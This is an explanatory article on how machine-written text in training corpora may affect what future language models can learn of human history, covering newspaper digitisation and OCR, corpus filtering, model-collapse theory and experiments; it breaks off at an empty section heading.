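# Machine-written text in training data and what future AI can learn of human history

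## How the written past becomes training data

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a piece of text continues. It learns this from a very large body of text, its training corpus, which is also the source of most of what it can tell a user about the past. Some of that text dates from the period in question, such as letters, newspapers, court records and books, but far more of it consists of textbooks, articles and web pages that people wrote afterwards. The corpus mixes these later accounts with the historical record, the surviving documents from which historians know the past.

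Language models have written a growing share of new text since late 2022, and later models train on some of it. It is an open question whether those later models can still learn a faithful account of human history and culture.

Developers measure the size of a corpus in tokens, the short strings of characters into which software splits text before training. English averages roughly 1.25 tokens a word. Machine-written text is text that a language model generated or substantially rewrote. Synthetic data is model output used as training data, whether a developer produced it on purpose or a web crawler collected it along with other text. Much of the concern is about model collapse, the loss of information about the original data when models train on the output of earlier models.

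### One newspaper report, from paper to answer

Suppose that a weekly paper in a Massachusetts mill town reported a strike in 1874, and that no other account of the strike exists. For a future model to learn about the strike from that report, four conditions have to hold:

1. The report survives, on paper, on film or as a scan.
2. Someone can identify it as genuine and date it.
3. It enters a training corpus with enough weight to make a difference.
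4. The trained model retains its content.

Short names for these are survival, identification, weight and retention.

Whether an old newspaper issue survives depends first on whether a library kept it. According to *UK Newspaper Data*, the British Library holds about 60 million newspaper issues, or 450 million pages. Many issues are lost, especially from before 1800, and only a fraction of what remains has been digitised. In the United States, a federally funded programme catalogued newspapers at risk and microfilmed a selection of them between 1982 and 2011. Institutions across the states now select and digitise papers under a successor programme, according to the Library of Congress' *Technical Information* page. The resulting online collection, Chronicling America, passed 20 million pages in September 2022, the Library of Congress announced.

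Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts scanned pages into the characters a text model needs. Newspapers are hard for OCR because their columns are narrow, their type is small and an article may sit between a patent medicine advertisement and a shipping notice. *American Stories* (2023), a dataset drawn from Chronicling America, exists because the collection's own page-level transcripts often scramble headlines, articles and advertisements together, making them too poor for training a language model.

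*Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round this, which Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative and the Boston Public Library applied to 1,473,635 scans of newspaper pages from 1795 to 1930. A small image model first draws a box around each self-contained item, such as the strike report. There are about 56 boxes to a page and 83 million in all. Two OCR programs then read every box. One is Tesseract, a conventional engine, and the other is a vision-language model, which takes in an image and writes out text. Further programs separate articles from advertisements, work out the reading order and detect the language. The resulting text comes to 16.3 billion tokens, about a third of them from advertisements.

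Newspapers are fairly easy to identify, because their mastheads carry a date and librarians have catalogued their titles. Each Chronicling America link encodes the newspaper's identifier, the issue date, the edition and the page. Other documents are harder. The file of a scanned book, for example, can contain later text even when the book is dated correctly. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, assembled 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, most of it from scanned books, and had to remove ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' notes that libraries had added later. They note that an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

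The largest single source of web text for training is Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation whose free public archive holds repeated snapshots of the web going back to 2008. Common Crawl says that the archive exceeds 10 petabytes and that a new crawl, typically of more than two billion pages, appears about once a month. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) noted that the crawler prioritises sites that many others link to, that the collection is heavily skewed towards English, and that a growing number of sites, including the *New York Times*, block the crawler. Developers mostly train on filtered versions of the archive. One of these, FineWeb, contains 15 trillion tokens. Luo and colleagues' two centuries of English text are less than half of one per cent of that size.

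Filtering can remove the strike report altogether. One common filter relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens) ),

so that a perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. Lower is better. Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, describe an open French-English model whose developers scored the *American Stories* articles in this way, with a small statistical model trained on Wikipedia, and threw out everything above 2,310. They chose the threshold by inspecting the results. Bad OCR raises perplexity, which is why the filter works. But dialect, old spelling and lists of prices presumably raise it too when the yardstick is a modern encyclopaedia.

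Developers then decide how many times the model should see each source. The Lucie corpus contains 14.3 billion tokens of *American Stories*, a newspaper collection, and 7.9 billion of English Wikipedia. The model saw the newspapers one and a half times and Wikipedia three times, so Wikipedia supplied slightly more of the training tokens than a collection nearly twice its size. Lucie is a favourable case for historical text because its developers set out to include cultural heritage material, but about three quarters of the corpus before repetition still came from the web.

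Retention is the least visible of the four conditions, though researchers can measure it from outside. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For the 16 models that suited their main analysis, quality followed

quality = σ( α·log₁₀P + β·log₁₀S + γ ),

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often it appears in training text, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the curve to the data. The two variables explained 60 per cent of the variation across four model families, and 74 to 94 per cent within single families. The explanation the researchers favour is interference. A model stores more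 facts than it has room to keep apart; repetition strengthens the trace of a fact, and a larger model has less background noise.

Scholarly references differ from mill strikes, and even the most obscure topics in that test had a small literature. But *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same dependence for general facts, using counts from the training text of the open model OLMo. The chance of correct recall rose roughly in line with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, so a strike with one surviving report would be among the facts least likely to be recalled. Larger models may partly make up for this rarity. In the middle of Smith and colleagues' curve, ten times as many parameters added about 0.22 to the quality score in the Llama family, while ten times as many works on a topic added about 0.08 across families.

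If the model does answer a question about the strike, it answers with hindsight. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that a model trained on modern text encodes later events, which no prompt fully removes. They compare it to a historian of the Munich Agreement who cannot forget the war that followed. Some systems also search the web or a document store while they answer, which is one of the uses *American Stories* proposes for its articles. Such a system can find the report without having retained it from training, but the report still has to survive and be distinguished from an imitation.

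### How machine-written text can interfere

Dilution is the mildest way machine-written text can do damage. The old documents remain in the corpus as new machine-written pages join it, but a developer trains on a limited number of tokens, so each old document is likely to get a smaller share of them. That reduces the document's weight in training and, as a result, its retention by the model. Developers can counter this by repeating the sources they value, as Lucie's developers did with Wikipedia, if they can identify those sources. Large numbers of imitations of old documents would make that identification harder.

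Replacing the original with machine-written text is worse. A local newspaper's website might delete its archive and keep generated summaries, or a developer might rewrite an old corpus with a model and discard the source. Once the last copy of the original is gone, reweighting the training data cannot recover it.

Alteration leaves the original document intact but changes the copy that people and machines read. For a damaged advertisement for storage rooms in the Boston newspapers, Tesseract produced garbled text such as "Revs s may he found", whereas a vision-language model returned a clean, correct sentence that included letters missing from the scan. Cargnelutti and colleagues call this a helpful hallucination and add that the same mechanism can produce errors. Those errors are harder for a reader to notice than garbled text because a fluent wrong word looks just like a right one.

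The risk is greater when a model corrects a transcript without seeing the page. Libraries hold an enormous backlog of poor transcripts from older OCR software, and most can't afford to run the scans through better software, so researchers have tried having language models repair the text alone. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran a contest to test this on English, French and German print from the seventeenth to the twentieth century, described in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*. The systems could improve the transcripts significantly, but a recurring fault was overcorrection, in which a system changed text that was already nearly right. The organisers point out that a model alters the source when it modernises vocabulary or adds something plausible that was never there. Someone could in principle redo the work from the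 scan, but the altered transcript may be the only version that ever reaches a search engine or a training corpus.

### Why the line falls in late 2022

People who want a corpus of human writing usually cut it off at 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, or a little earlier. Language models could already write passable paragraphs before that date, but few people had access to one. Afterwards, anyone with a browser could produce pages of fluent text for free. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that the share of web pages containing machine-written text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24 per cent in August 2026. They also rely on a cutoff, treating crawls from before 2022 as almost entirely human-written to estimate how often detection software mistakes human text for machine text.

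The year 2022 is a crude boundary for judging whether any single text is human-written. Free machine translation had been filling web pages since the 2000s, spammers had long used software to reword stolen articles, and some news agencies published company results and match reports from templates. OpenAI's GPT-3, which could write whole articles, dates from 2020. Machine-written text was less common then than it later became, so a text from 2021 is very probably human, but not certainly. A text from 2024 may also be entirely human, and a corpus that stops in 2022 leaves out everything people have written since.

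For the historical record, the date of a copy matters as well as the date of the document. Common Crawl's raw files cannot change once written, so a snapshot from 2021 is good evidence that its contents existed in 2021. A page captured in 2026 may contain a paragraph written the week before or a diary from 1874. The latest of the Boston newspapers appeared in 1930, but a vision-language model wrote the transcripts nearly a century later.

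### What "undistorted" can mean

The historical record does not contain an undistorted picture of the 1870s, so no corpus could give one. Most people in most periods left no writing, and those who did were disproportionately literate, propertied and male. In *Whose news?*, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) compare digital newspaper collections to Russian dolls, because the sample a researcher uses sits several layers inside the society it is supposed to represent. Victorian newspapers had commercial reasons to reflect the outlook of the propertied classes, and few addressed the working-class majority. About 20 per cent of the British titles published had been digitised by 2021. The digitised sample misses the steep growth in titles during the 1860s and 1870s, and it over-represents the party press, especially Liberal papers, at the expense of independent and neutral ones.

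More scanning would not settle the matter, since people can reasonably disagree about what a fair sample is. Beelen and colleagues measured the British collection against three standards. Under the first, a sample should mirror the press as it was, so it may pass even if it contains no radical newspapers. Under the second, it should give every political tendency equal space, which greatly inflates some small groups. The third falls between these two, and the researcher chooses the weights. How biased the collection looked over time depended on which standard was used.

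A more workable standard for machine learning is no further loss relative to what survives. A model trained in 2030 or 2050 would meet it if it could learn all that can be learned from the surviving documents, whether or not those documents were fair to begin with. This standard is modest, and one could object that it treats old exclusions as a neutral baseline. Göttlich and colleagues report a version of that objection from a workshop in Zurich, where a speaker named Ahmad argued that models of the past inherit the inequalities of archives, digitisation and dominant languages, and so risk reproducing colonial hierarchies.

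Documents that have survived can still be lost when they are processed into training data, and these losses do not fall evenly. Beelen and colleagues found far more OCR errors among the characteristic words of cheap newspapers than among those of expensive ones, possibly because the paper and ink were worse. A perplexity filter would tend to discard those pages. *American Stories* left out foreign-language newspapers because ordinary OCR handled them badly.

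## What the mathematics says about repeated training on model output

The strike report of 1874 could survive with a reliable date and enter a training corpus, and a model built decades later might still contain no information about the strike because it was trained mostly on the output of earlier models. Mathematicians have worked out how fast this loss can happen, and when it need not happen, for models far simpler than any language model. Their papers seem to contradict one another, in large part because they make different assumptions about what happens to the original documents and use the term "model collapse" differently.

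### The original definition

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process across successive generations of models. The text each model produces enters the next model's training data and pollutes it, so the next model learns a distorted version of the original data. In the early stage, models lose information about the tail of the distribution, or rare content, such as a little-documented event or an uncommon view. In the late stage, they converge on a distribution that barely resembles the original and often varies much less.

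Three kinds of error build up as each model trains on the output of the one before. The main one is finite sampling error. A limited batch of text can miss rare items by chance, and the next model cannot learn what its training text lacks. This error would disappear if the batch were infinitely large. The second is limited expressiveness, which means that a model cannot represent the true distribution however much data it receives, just as a single bell curve cannot fit data with two peaks. The third, imperfect learning, comes from biases in the training procedure and would remain even with unlimited data and a fully expressive model.

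The general set-up in the paper by Shumailov and colleagues allows each training set to mix original data with the output of several generations. In their proofs, though, each model trains only on data from a single step. This arrangement is known as replacement, because each generation's text replaces the earlier data.

### A rare account under replacement

The simplest proof considers only the error from finite sampling and ignores the other two. If a share q of all documents mentions an event, the probability that none of the documents in a random sample of M mention it is (1 − q)^M. Suppose one document in a million mentions the strike, and a model that has learned every share exactly writes a million new documents. Then q = 1/M, and the chance that none of them mentions the strike is about 1/e, or 37 per cent.

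When the strike does get through, one new document may mention it, or two or three, and each of those runs the same risk in the next round. If L_k is the chance that the account has vanished after k generations, then

L₁ = exp(−1), and L_(k+1) = exp( −(1 − L_k) ).

This gives 37 per cent after one generation, 53 per cent after two, 63 per cent after three and 84 per cent after ten. Victorian mathematicians studied the extinction of family names in much the same way.

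Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, cover accounts that start with more than one copy. For an account with λ copies in a large corpus, the chance of loss by generation k is about exp(−λ·g_k), where g₁ = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g_k). Their formula gives these chances of loss:

| Copies in the original corpus | After 1 generation | After 3 | After 10 | After 100 |
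|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.9% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 14% |

The time it takes to forget an item grows roughly in proportion to how often it appeared in the original data. Suresh and colleagues find this reassuring for common words and phrases. It is much less reassuring for the historical record, where a great deal is known from only one document.

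If the process continues indefinitely, every document eventually tells the same story, leaving nothing else to sample. An account's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, q, so its chance of eventual loss is 1 − q. That is 99.9999 per cent for the strike, and 50 per cent even for an account found in half of all documents. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, calculated how long this total collapse takes. The expected number of generations is proportional to the number of data points multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. With as much text as the web holds, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed total collapse, but the strike faces its greatest risk of loss in the first generation.

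The average number of copies per account stays at one, counting lost accounts as zero, so the 16 per cent of single-copy accounts that survive ten generations must average about six copies each. The record would contain fewer obscure events, and those that remained would look better attested than they were.

All this assumes that the models have no bias against rare material. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) concludes that to prevent collapse, the sample must grow from one generation to the next, and must grow faster when estimation is biased. In the example, if each model reproduced rare accounts at 90 per cent of their proper rate, the chance of losing a single-copy account within ten generations would rise from 84 to 92 per cent. The chance of losing an account with 100 copies within a hundred generations would rise from 14 per cent to almost certain.

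Language models do not draw whole documents from a list. They can give some probability to a sentence they have never seen, and several documents may support the same fact. Either would slow the loss. But a model may also fail to retain a document in its training text, and the example assumes this cannot happen.

### The bell curve that narrows

Accounts of an event also differ by degree. Suppose that a number measures how sympathetic each account of the strike is to the strikers. A very simple model calculates the mean and the variance of these numbers and then draws a new set of the same size from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with that mean and variance. The next model does the same with the new set. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, as the number of generations n grows,

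E[ W₂²( N(μₙ, Σₙ), D₀ ) ] → ∞, and Σₙ → 0 with probability 1.

D₀ is the original distribution, and N(μₙ, Σₙ) is the bell curve at generation n, with mean μₙ and variance Σₙ. W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. E is the average over all possible runs. Over successive generations, the spread shrinks toward zero, and the average squared distance from the original grows without limit.

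The spread shrinks because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, and repeated multiplication by such factors tends towards zero. For example, a factor of 1.5 followed by one of 0.5 leaves 0.75 of the original variance. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows for a different reason, which is that the mean drifts at random away from its starting point. In the strike example, every account would end up with the same randomly determined attitude to the strikers.

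According to Suresh and colleagues, this takes roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation, so a million accounts would need about a million generations. Under these ideal conditions, the range of opinion about well-documented events would last far longer than most single-copy accounts.

### When the originals stay

The proofs so far assume that the old data is thrown away after every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when data accumulates, with each generation's output added to the original and earlier data. They did this for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship, building on earlier work by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe on the case where new data replaces the old.

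In their set-up, a quantity y depends on d inputs x through true weights w*, plus random noise of variance σ²:

y = x·w* + noise.

The first model estimates w* from T real examples. It then generates T new values of y for the same inputs, with fresh noise added. Under replacement, the second model trains on these new values alone. Under accumulation it trains on both batches without knowing which is real, the third model trains on three batches, and so on. The error is the average squared error on new real cases, leaving out the noise that no model could predict. For the nth model it is

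replacement: C · n

accumulation: C · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds C · π²/6,

where C = σ²d/(T − d − 1) is the error of the first model. Since π²/6 is about 1.64, accumulation can never make the error more than 64 per cent worse than it was at the start.

Under replacement, each model keeps all of its predecessor's error and adds its own. Under accumulation, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives, so its noise moves the estimate 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. These additions shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, so the total error stays bounded.

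One could object that accumulation wins merely because its training sets are larger. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore include a case, which they credit to Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, in which the training set grows at the same pace but contains only fresh output from the latest model. Each round then adds about 1/i instead of 1/i², and the error grows like the logarithm of n, slowly but without limit. Here are the three cases as multiples of the first model's error:

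| Generation | Replacement | Growing sets, originals deleted | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

The bound still holds at the hundredth generation, when only one per cent of the accumulated data is real. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) examines the same constant for a wider range of statistical models. However, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Barzilai and Shamir as finding that accumulating data prevents collapse only under regularity conditions, which are technical assumptions that exclude badly behaved models.

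Accumulation removes the worst danger for the strike report, because the document always stays in the pool. But the theorem concerns average error, and one event in a million hardly affects an average. Suppose ten generations each add a million documents, none of which mentions the strike. The report is then one document among eleven million. A developer who can train on only a million of them, chosen at random, has a one in eleven chance of including it. Schaeffer and colleagues consider such sampling from a growing pool perhaps more realistic than either pure case. They report that average error seems to level off there too, though no one had proved this as of their paper.

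### When more data stops helping

Most real training sets mix human and machine-written text. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) analyzes such mixtures using a simple statistical model of language. In this setting, training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse, but when real data is included, the outcome depends on how much synthetic data a developer adds.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a harsher conclusion, again for linear regression. Their training set has n examples, of which a share p₂ is synthetic. The synthetic examples follow slightly wrong weights, and c² measures how wrong. When n is large compared with the number of inputs d, the error is approximately

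σ²·d/n + p₂²·c².

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the training set size, n, grows. The second does not depend on n, so collecting more data cannot reduce the error below a certain level unless the synthetic share falls towards zero.

With σ² = 1, d = 100, c² = 1 and a synthetic share of one per cent, the floor is 0.0001. A training set of a million examples adds a sampling error of the same size, for a total error of 0.0002. Ten million examples with the same synthetic share would reduce the total only to 0.00011, whereas ten million real examples would reduce it to 0.00001. So one per cent of synthetic data can cancel most of the benefit of a tenfold larger corpus. The model is still good in absolute terms, because the floor depends on the square of the synthetic share.

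This is compatible with the accumulation theorem, because the two papers define collapse differently. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit over generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues define it as larger training sets no longer improving performance. The accumulating regression collapses only under the second definition. At generation 10 it has ten times the original amount of data and 1.55 times the original error, whereas ten batches of real data would have cut the error to about a tenth of the original.

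The papers also differ over what is wrong with synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that it contains only random noise, which partly averages out as batches accumulate. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a systematic mistake, which never averages out. For history, systematic mistakes seem the greater worry. If several models repeat the same wrong date for the strike, the thousandth copy is no more likely than the first to correct it. The proof also covers human mistakes, because Dohmatob and colleagues use "synthetic" to mean any training data whose distribution differs from the real one. Poor OCR or a partisan selection of newspapers would qualify, so a corpus of purely human text also has error floors.

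Giving synthetic examples less weight removes the floor only if the weight goes to zero as the data grows, and the developer has to know which examples are synthetic to do this. In this analysis, poor synthetic data generally harms larger models more, although this can reverse once a model is large enough relative to its training set.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions in use, sometimes several in one paper. Three concern average error: it rises catastrophically, it rises at all, or it rises without limit. Another concerns the value of additional data, as in *Strong Model Collapse*. The remaining four describe changes in the shape of what the model has learned, and these matter most for history:

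- Variety shrinks towards nothing, so that every account of the strike reads alike.
- Distinct groups in the data disappear or blur together, and two strikes in neighbouring towns become one.
- The tail disappears, and the strike with it.
- Invented material appears, such as a strike that never took place.

A model could do any one of these without doing the others. It could also do all four for obscure subjects while its average error barely changed.

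Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph because they define collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator repeatedly on its own output and found that the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the plateau as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. Researchers still do not agree on a definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which deals with several models that learn from one another, defines collapse as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would have given. By that standard, accumulation also leads to collapse.

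Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the popular fear that polluted data will make future models useless depends on unrealistic assumptions. Developers don't discard existing data after training a model. They use more data each time and filter it better, and the leading companies already hold large collections of human text from before machine-written text became widespread. Schaeffer and colleagues predict that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit. They are much more pessimistic about the tail, where they expect rare content to be lost, though they say it is unclear how much and how quickly.

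This is a position paper, and two of its four authors, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation theorem. It still makes a strong case that replacement does not describe the whole web, where data accumulates. The case is weaker for a single archive. A newspaper that keeps only generated summaries has replaced its own part of the record, and the arithmetic for single-copy accounts applies there.

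They also concede that, to their knowledge, nobody had connected the definitions other than average error to assumptions about whether data accumulates, so the π²/6 bound had no counterpart for the tail. Work on rare content continues. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), for example, aims to predict its loss from a single generation of training.

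### Models that meet their own output

A model may later be trained on its own claims about the strike. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies when this makes learning impossible in principle. It builds on a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan devised in 2024. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a known collection and reveals valid examples one at a time. After each example, the generator produces a string. The generator wins if, from some point on, every string it produces is both valid and new. Racca and colleagues add one rule, called replay, which lets the adversary also present the generator's own earlier outputs as examples, including the invalid ones.

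The harm from replay depends on what the generator has to guarantee. If a fixed number of distinct examples is enough for every language in the collection, replay does no harm, because the generator can repeat the first example, which is certainly valid, until it has seen that many.

Generation can become impossible when the number of examples needed may depend on the language. Racca and colleagues prove this using whole numbers in place of strings. One possible language consists of all the positive numbers. Each of the others consists of the numbers from 1 up to some limit, together with zero and all the negative numbers. Suppose the generator must succeed on the first language after seeing five examples, and the adversary shows it 1 to 5. The generator must now produce new positive numbers, say 6, then 7, and the adversary feeds each of them back. But the adversary could also present this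 sequence if the true language's limit were 5, and then 6, 7 and everything after them would be the generator's own mistakes, shown to it again as examples. No strategy can succeed in both cases.

A generator that only has to succeed eventually, with no limit on the number of examples, can do so despite replay for every collection whose languages can be numbered one by one. For some larger collections, a single replayed example is enough to make it fail. The generator does worst when it must commit to a whole language at each step, which is closer to releasing a model than to writing one sentence. Replay can then make success impossible with only four candidate languages.

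The strategies that work have practical counterparts. One is to ignore any example that matches an earlier output, as a developer does when filtering out watermarked text. Another is for the generator never to produce certain informative strings, so that any that appear among the examples must be genuine. Racca and colleagues acknowledge that withholding strings may conflict with the wish for varied output.

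These are worst-case results. They assume exact copies and an adversary who picks the training data, whereas text on the web gets paraphrased, edited and mixed with the output of other models, and no real adversary picks it. To win the game, the generator must also produce valid new strings indefinitely, but it does not have to cover the whole language, so a model could win without ever mentioning the strike.

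### Many models, shared corpora

Most of the theory follows a single line of successive models. In practice, many developers train on overlapping data, and their models' output flows back into it. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) describes this exchange with the equations used for infectious disease. It treats corpora and models as two populations whose members are susceptible, infected or recovered. A corpus counts as infected when its synthetic share is high enough to harm the models trained on it, and as recovered once someone has filtered it. Infection spreads in both directions between corpora and models.

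The main result is a reproduction number, as in epidemiology:

R₀ = √( β_D·β_M / [ (γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M) ] ).

The subscripts D and M stand for data and models. β is the rate at which members of a population become contaminated, γ the rate at which filtering or clean retraining restores them, and μ the rate at which they go out of use. Contamination persists if the expression is above 1, while a small outbreak dies away if it is below 1. Because the terms for the two populations are multiplied together, better filtering of corpora can bring the system below the threshold even if developers don't change their models.

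Wang calculates an R₀ of 1.10 in an optimistic scenario, 2.62 in a baseline scenario and 6.63 in a pessimistic one. The evidence for these numbers is thin. Wang estimates the contamination rate for corpora by fitting a line to six values for the machine-written share of the web, which rise from about 5 per cent in January 2023 to 74 per cent in April 2025. Wang cites the 74 per cent in the introduction as a recent estimate for newly indexed pages, but explains in the appendix that it was extrapolated from the earlier values, not independently measured. Visokay and colleagues' estimate, for a date more than a year later, is about a third as high. The rate at which people clean up corpora is also an order-of-magnitude guess, and R₀ is more sensitive to it than to any other quantity.

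Wang calls the numbers conditional scenario outputs, which is fair. An R₀ above 1 can still leave most corpora and models uninfected. In the basic version of the baseline scenario, the system settles with about 11 per cent of corpora and 19 per cent of models infected at any one time. The equations treat each corpus as either infected or not, so they cannot show which documents a model has lost information about. They are more useful for comparing remedies, and they plausibly rank detecting and removing synthetic text above most of the alternatives.

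### Conditions for loss, not forecasts

These proofs measure time in generations, not years. A generation is one complete round of training and writing. The web has no such rounds, because dozens of models of different ages add text to it at once, people edit some of that text, and a developer may train on this year's pages alongside a newspaper from 1874. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) also reports that one round of large-scale training on synthetic data does not necessarily make a model worse.

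The proofs also assume that the original data is the truth. They define error as distance from the distribution of the original documents, so a model that reproduced every omission and prejudice of the Victorian press would have zero error. This definition suits the standard of no further loss relative to what survives, but these theorems cannot be used to determine whether a model's account of the strike is correct.

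The theorems establish when loss is certain, likely or avoidable. An account that exists in a single copy is in serious danger if someone discards the original and trains on model output alone. If the original stays in the pool, the account is safe from deletion, though a model may still fail to learn it. To turn the 84 per cent into a forecast for the mill strike, one would need to know whether the newspaper still exists in a form that developers use, how many rounds of machine-written text lie between it and the model, and how faithfully each model passes on what appears only once in its training data. These have to be measured in archives, on the web and in real language models.

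## Experiments that train models on model output

Researchers have tested this theory on real language models, most of them small. The best-known experiment is in the 2024 *Nature* paper that also contains the proofs about vanishing accounts and narrowing bell curves. Shumailov and colleagues began with OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model that Meta had already trained on general text. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on WikiText-2, a smaller collection of Wikipedia articles. This cut the model's perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34.

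The researchers then divided the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. These continuations made up a synthetic dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They ran this loop for nine generations and repeated the whole experiment five times. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original text after the first round, but performance got only slightly worse when they included a random 10 per cent of the original text in every generation's training set.

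The paper shows how successive generations of the model continued a passage about who designed English parish church towers in the late Middle Ages. The first model wrote about a church in Guernsey that it dated to both the eighteenth century and the late nineteenth. The next generation wrote about a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The fifth produced a list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The sample shows the text drifting off its subject, but it is weak evidence about historical knowledge, because the first model was already inventing churches.

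Later models mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with a few strings that it would almost never have produced. So the range of text narrowed while new errors appeared. Repetition was not the whole cause, because perplexity doubled compared with the original when the researchers penalised repeated phrases.

Each generation of models received real Wikipedia text as prompts, which kept its output tied to the original subjects. But the models generated text by beam search, which compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable, so unusual wording was unlikely to appear in the output.

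### Keeping the original text

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested replacement against accumulation in models that they trained from scratch. Their corpus was TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the "original" data was machine-written. Each model produced a new set of stories as large as the first. The next model trained either on the new set alone or on everything so far. Converted from the losses they report, the perplexities were:

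| Model | First generation | Fourth, originals kept | Fourth, originals replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 7.8 | 7.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 6.7 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 |

After ten generations of replacement, the smallest model's perplexity had reached 18.4. Models trained on accumulated data did slightly better than the first generation, perhaps because they trained for more steps on a larger corpus. To separate the effect of corpus size from that of keeping the original stories, the researchers also grew the corpus at the same rate but filled it only with new machine-written stories. The larger corpus helped, but without the originals the smallest model's perplexity still reached 8.8 by the fourth generation.

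An image experiment in the same paper is more worrying for rare content. The researchers trained a series of image generators on photographs of celebrities, again keeping all the earlier data. Faces generated by the later models still varied in broad respects such as gender, but glasses and other accessories seemed to have disappeared. The models could still reproduce glasses accurately when given a photograph of someone wearing them. If text models behave the same way, a model might answer a direct question about the mill strike of 1874 but leave the strike out of every general account of the 1870s it writes, and the next model would learn from those accounts.

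Accumulation may also protect less well under ordinary conditions of use. Most of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' models wrote at a temperature of 1, a setting at which a model picks each token with exactly the probability it has calculated. A lower temperature favours the likelier tokens. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, point out that people almost never use a temperature of 1 in practice. At temperature T, a token with probability p gets a new probability proportional to

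p^(1/T).

Suppose 90 per cent of accounts call the events of 1874 a riot, 10 per cent call them a strike, and every model generates text at a temperature of 0.7. A model that had learned these shares perfectly would write "strike" 4.2 per cent of the time. A second model trained only on the first model's output would write it 1.1 per cent of the time, and a third trained only on the second's would write it 0.2 per cent of the time. The minority term can therefore disappear even without random sampling error.

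Benati and colleagues tested accumulation at both temperatures with an LSTM, an older type of neural network, trained on three novels. Its loss rose by 0.000096 per generation at a temperature of 1 and by 0.0087, about ninety times as fast, at 0.7. If those rates held for a hundred generations, perplexity would rise by about 1 per cent at a temperature of 1 and about 140 per cent at 0.7. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no such harm when their smallest model accumulated text written at a temperature of 0.3, but they followed it for only four generations.

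The severity of collapse depends heavily on how the training loop is set up. Benati and colleagues also ran a version of the *Nature* experiment on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, at a temperature of 0.8, and perplexity reached about 1,960 after 15 generations. By contrast, *SIGMA* (2026) describes only a mild narrowing over 50 generations when every generation restarted from the same base model. That result measures how similar the outputs were to one another, not whether they were true.

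### Whether rare facts fail first

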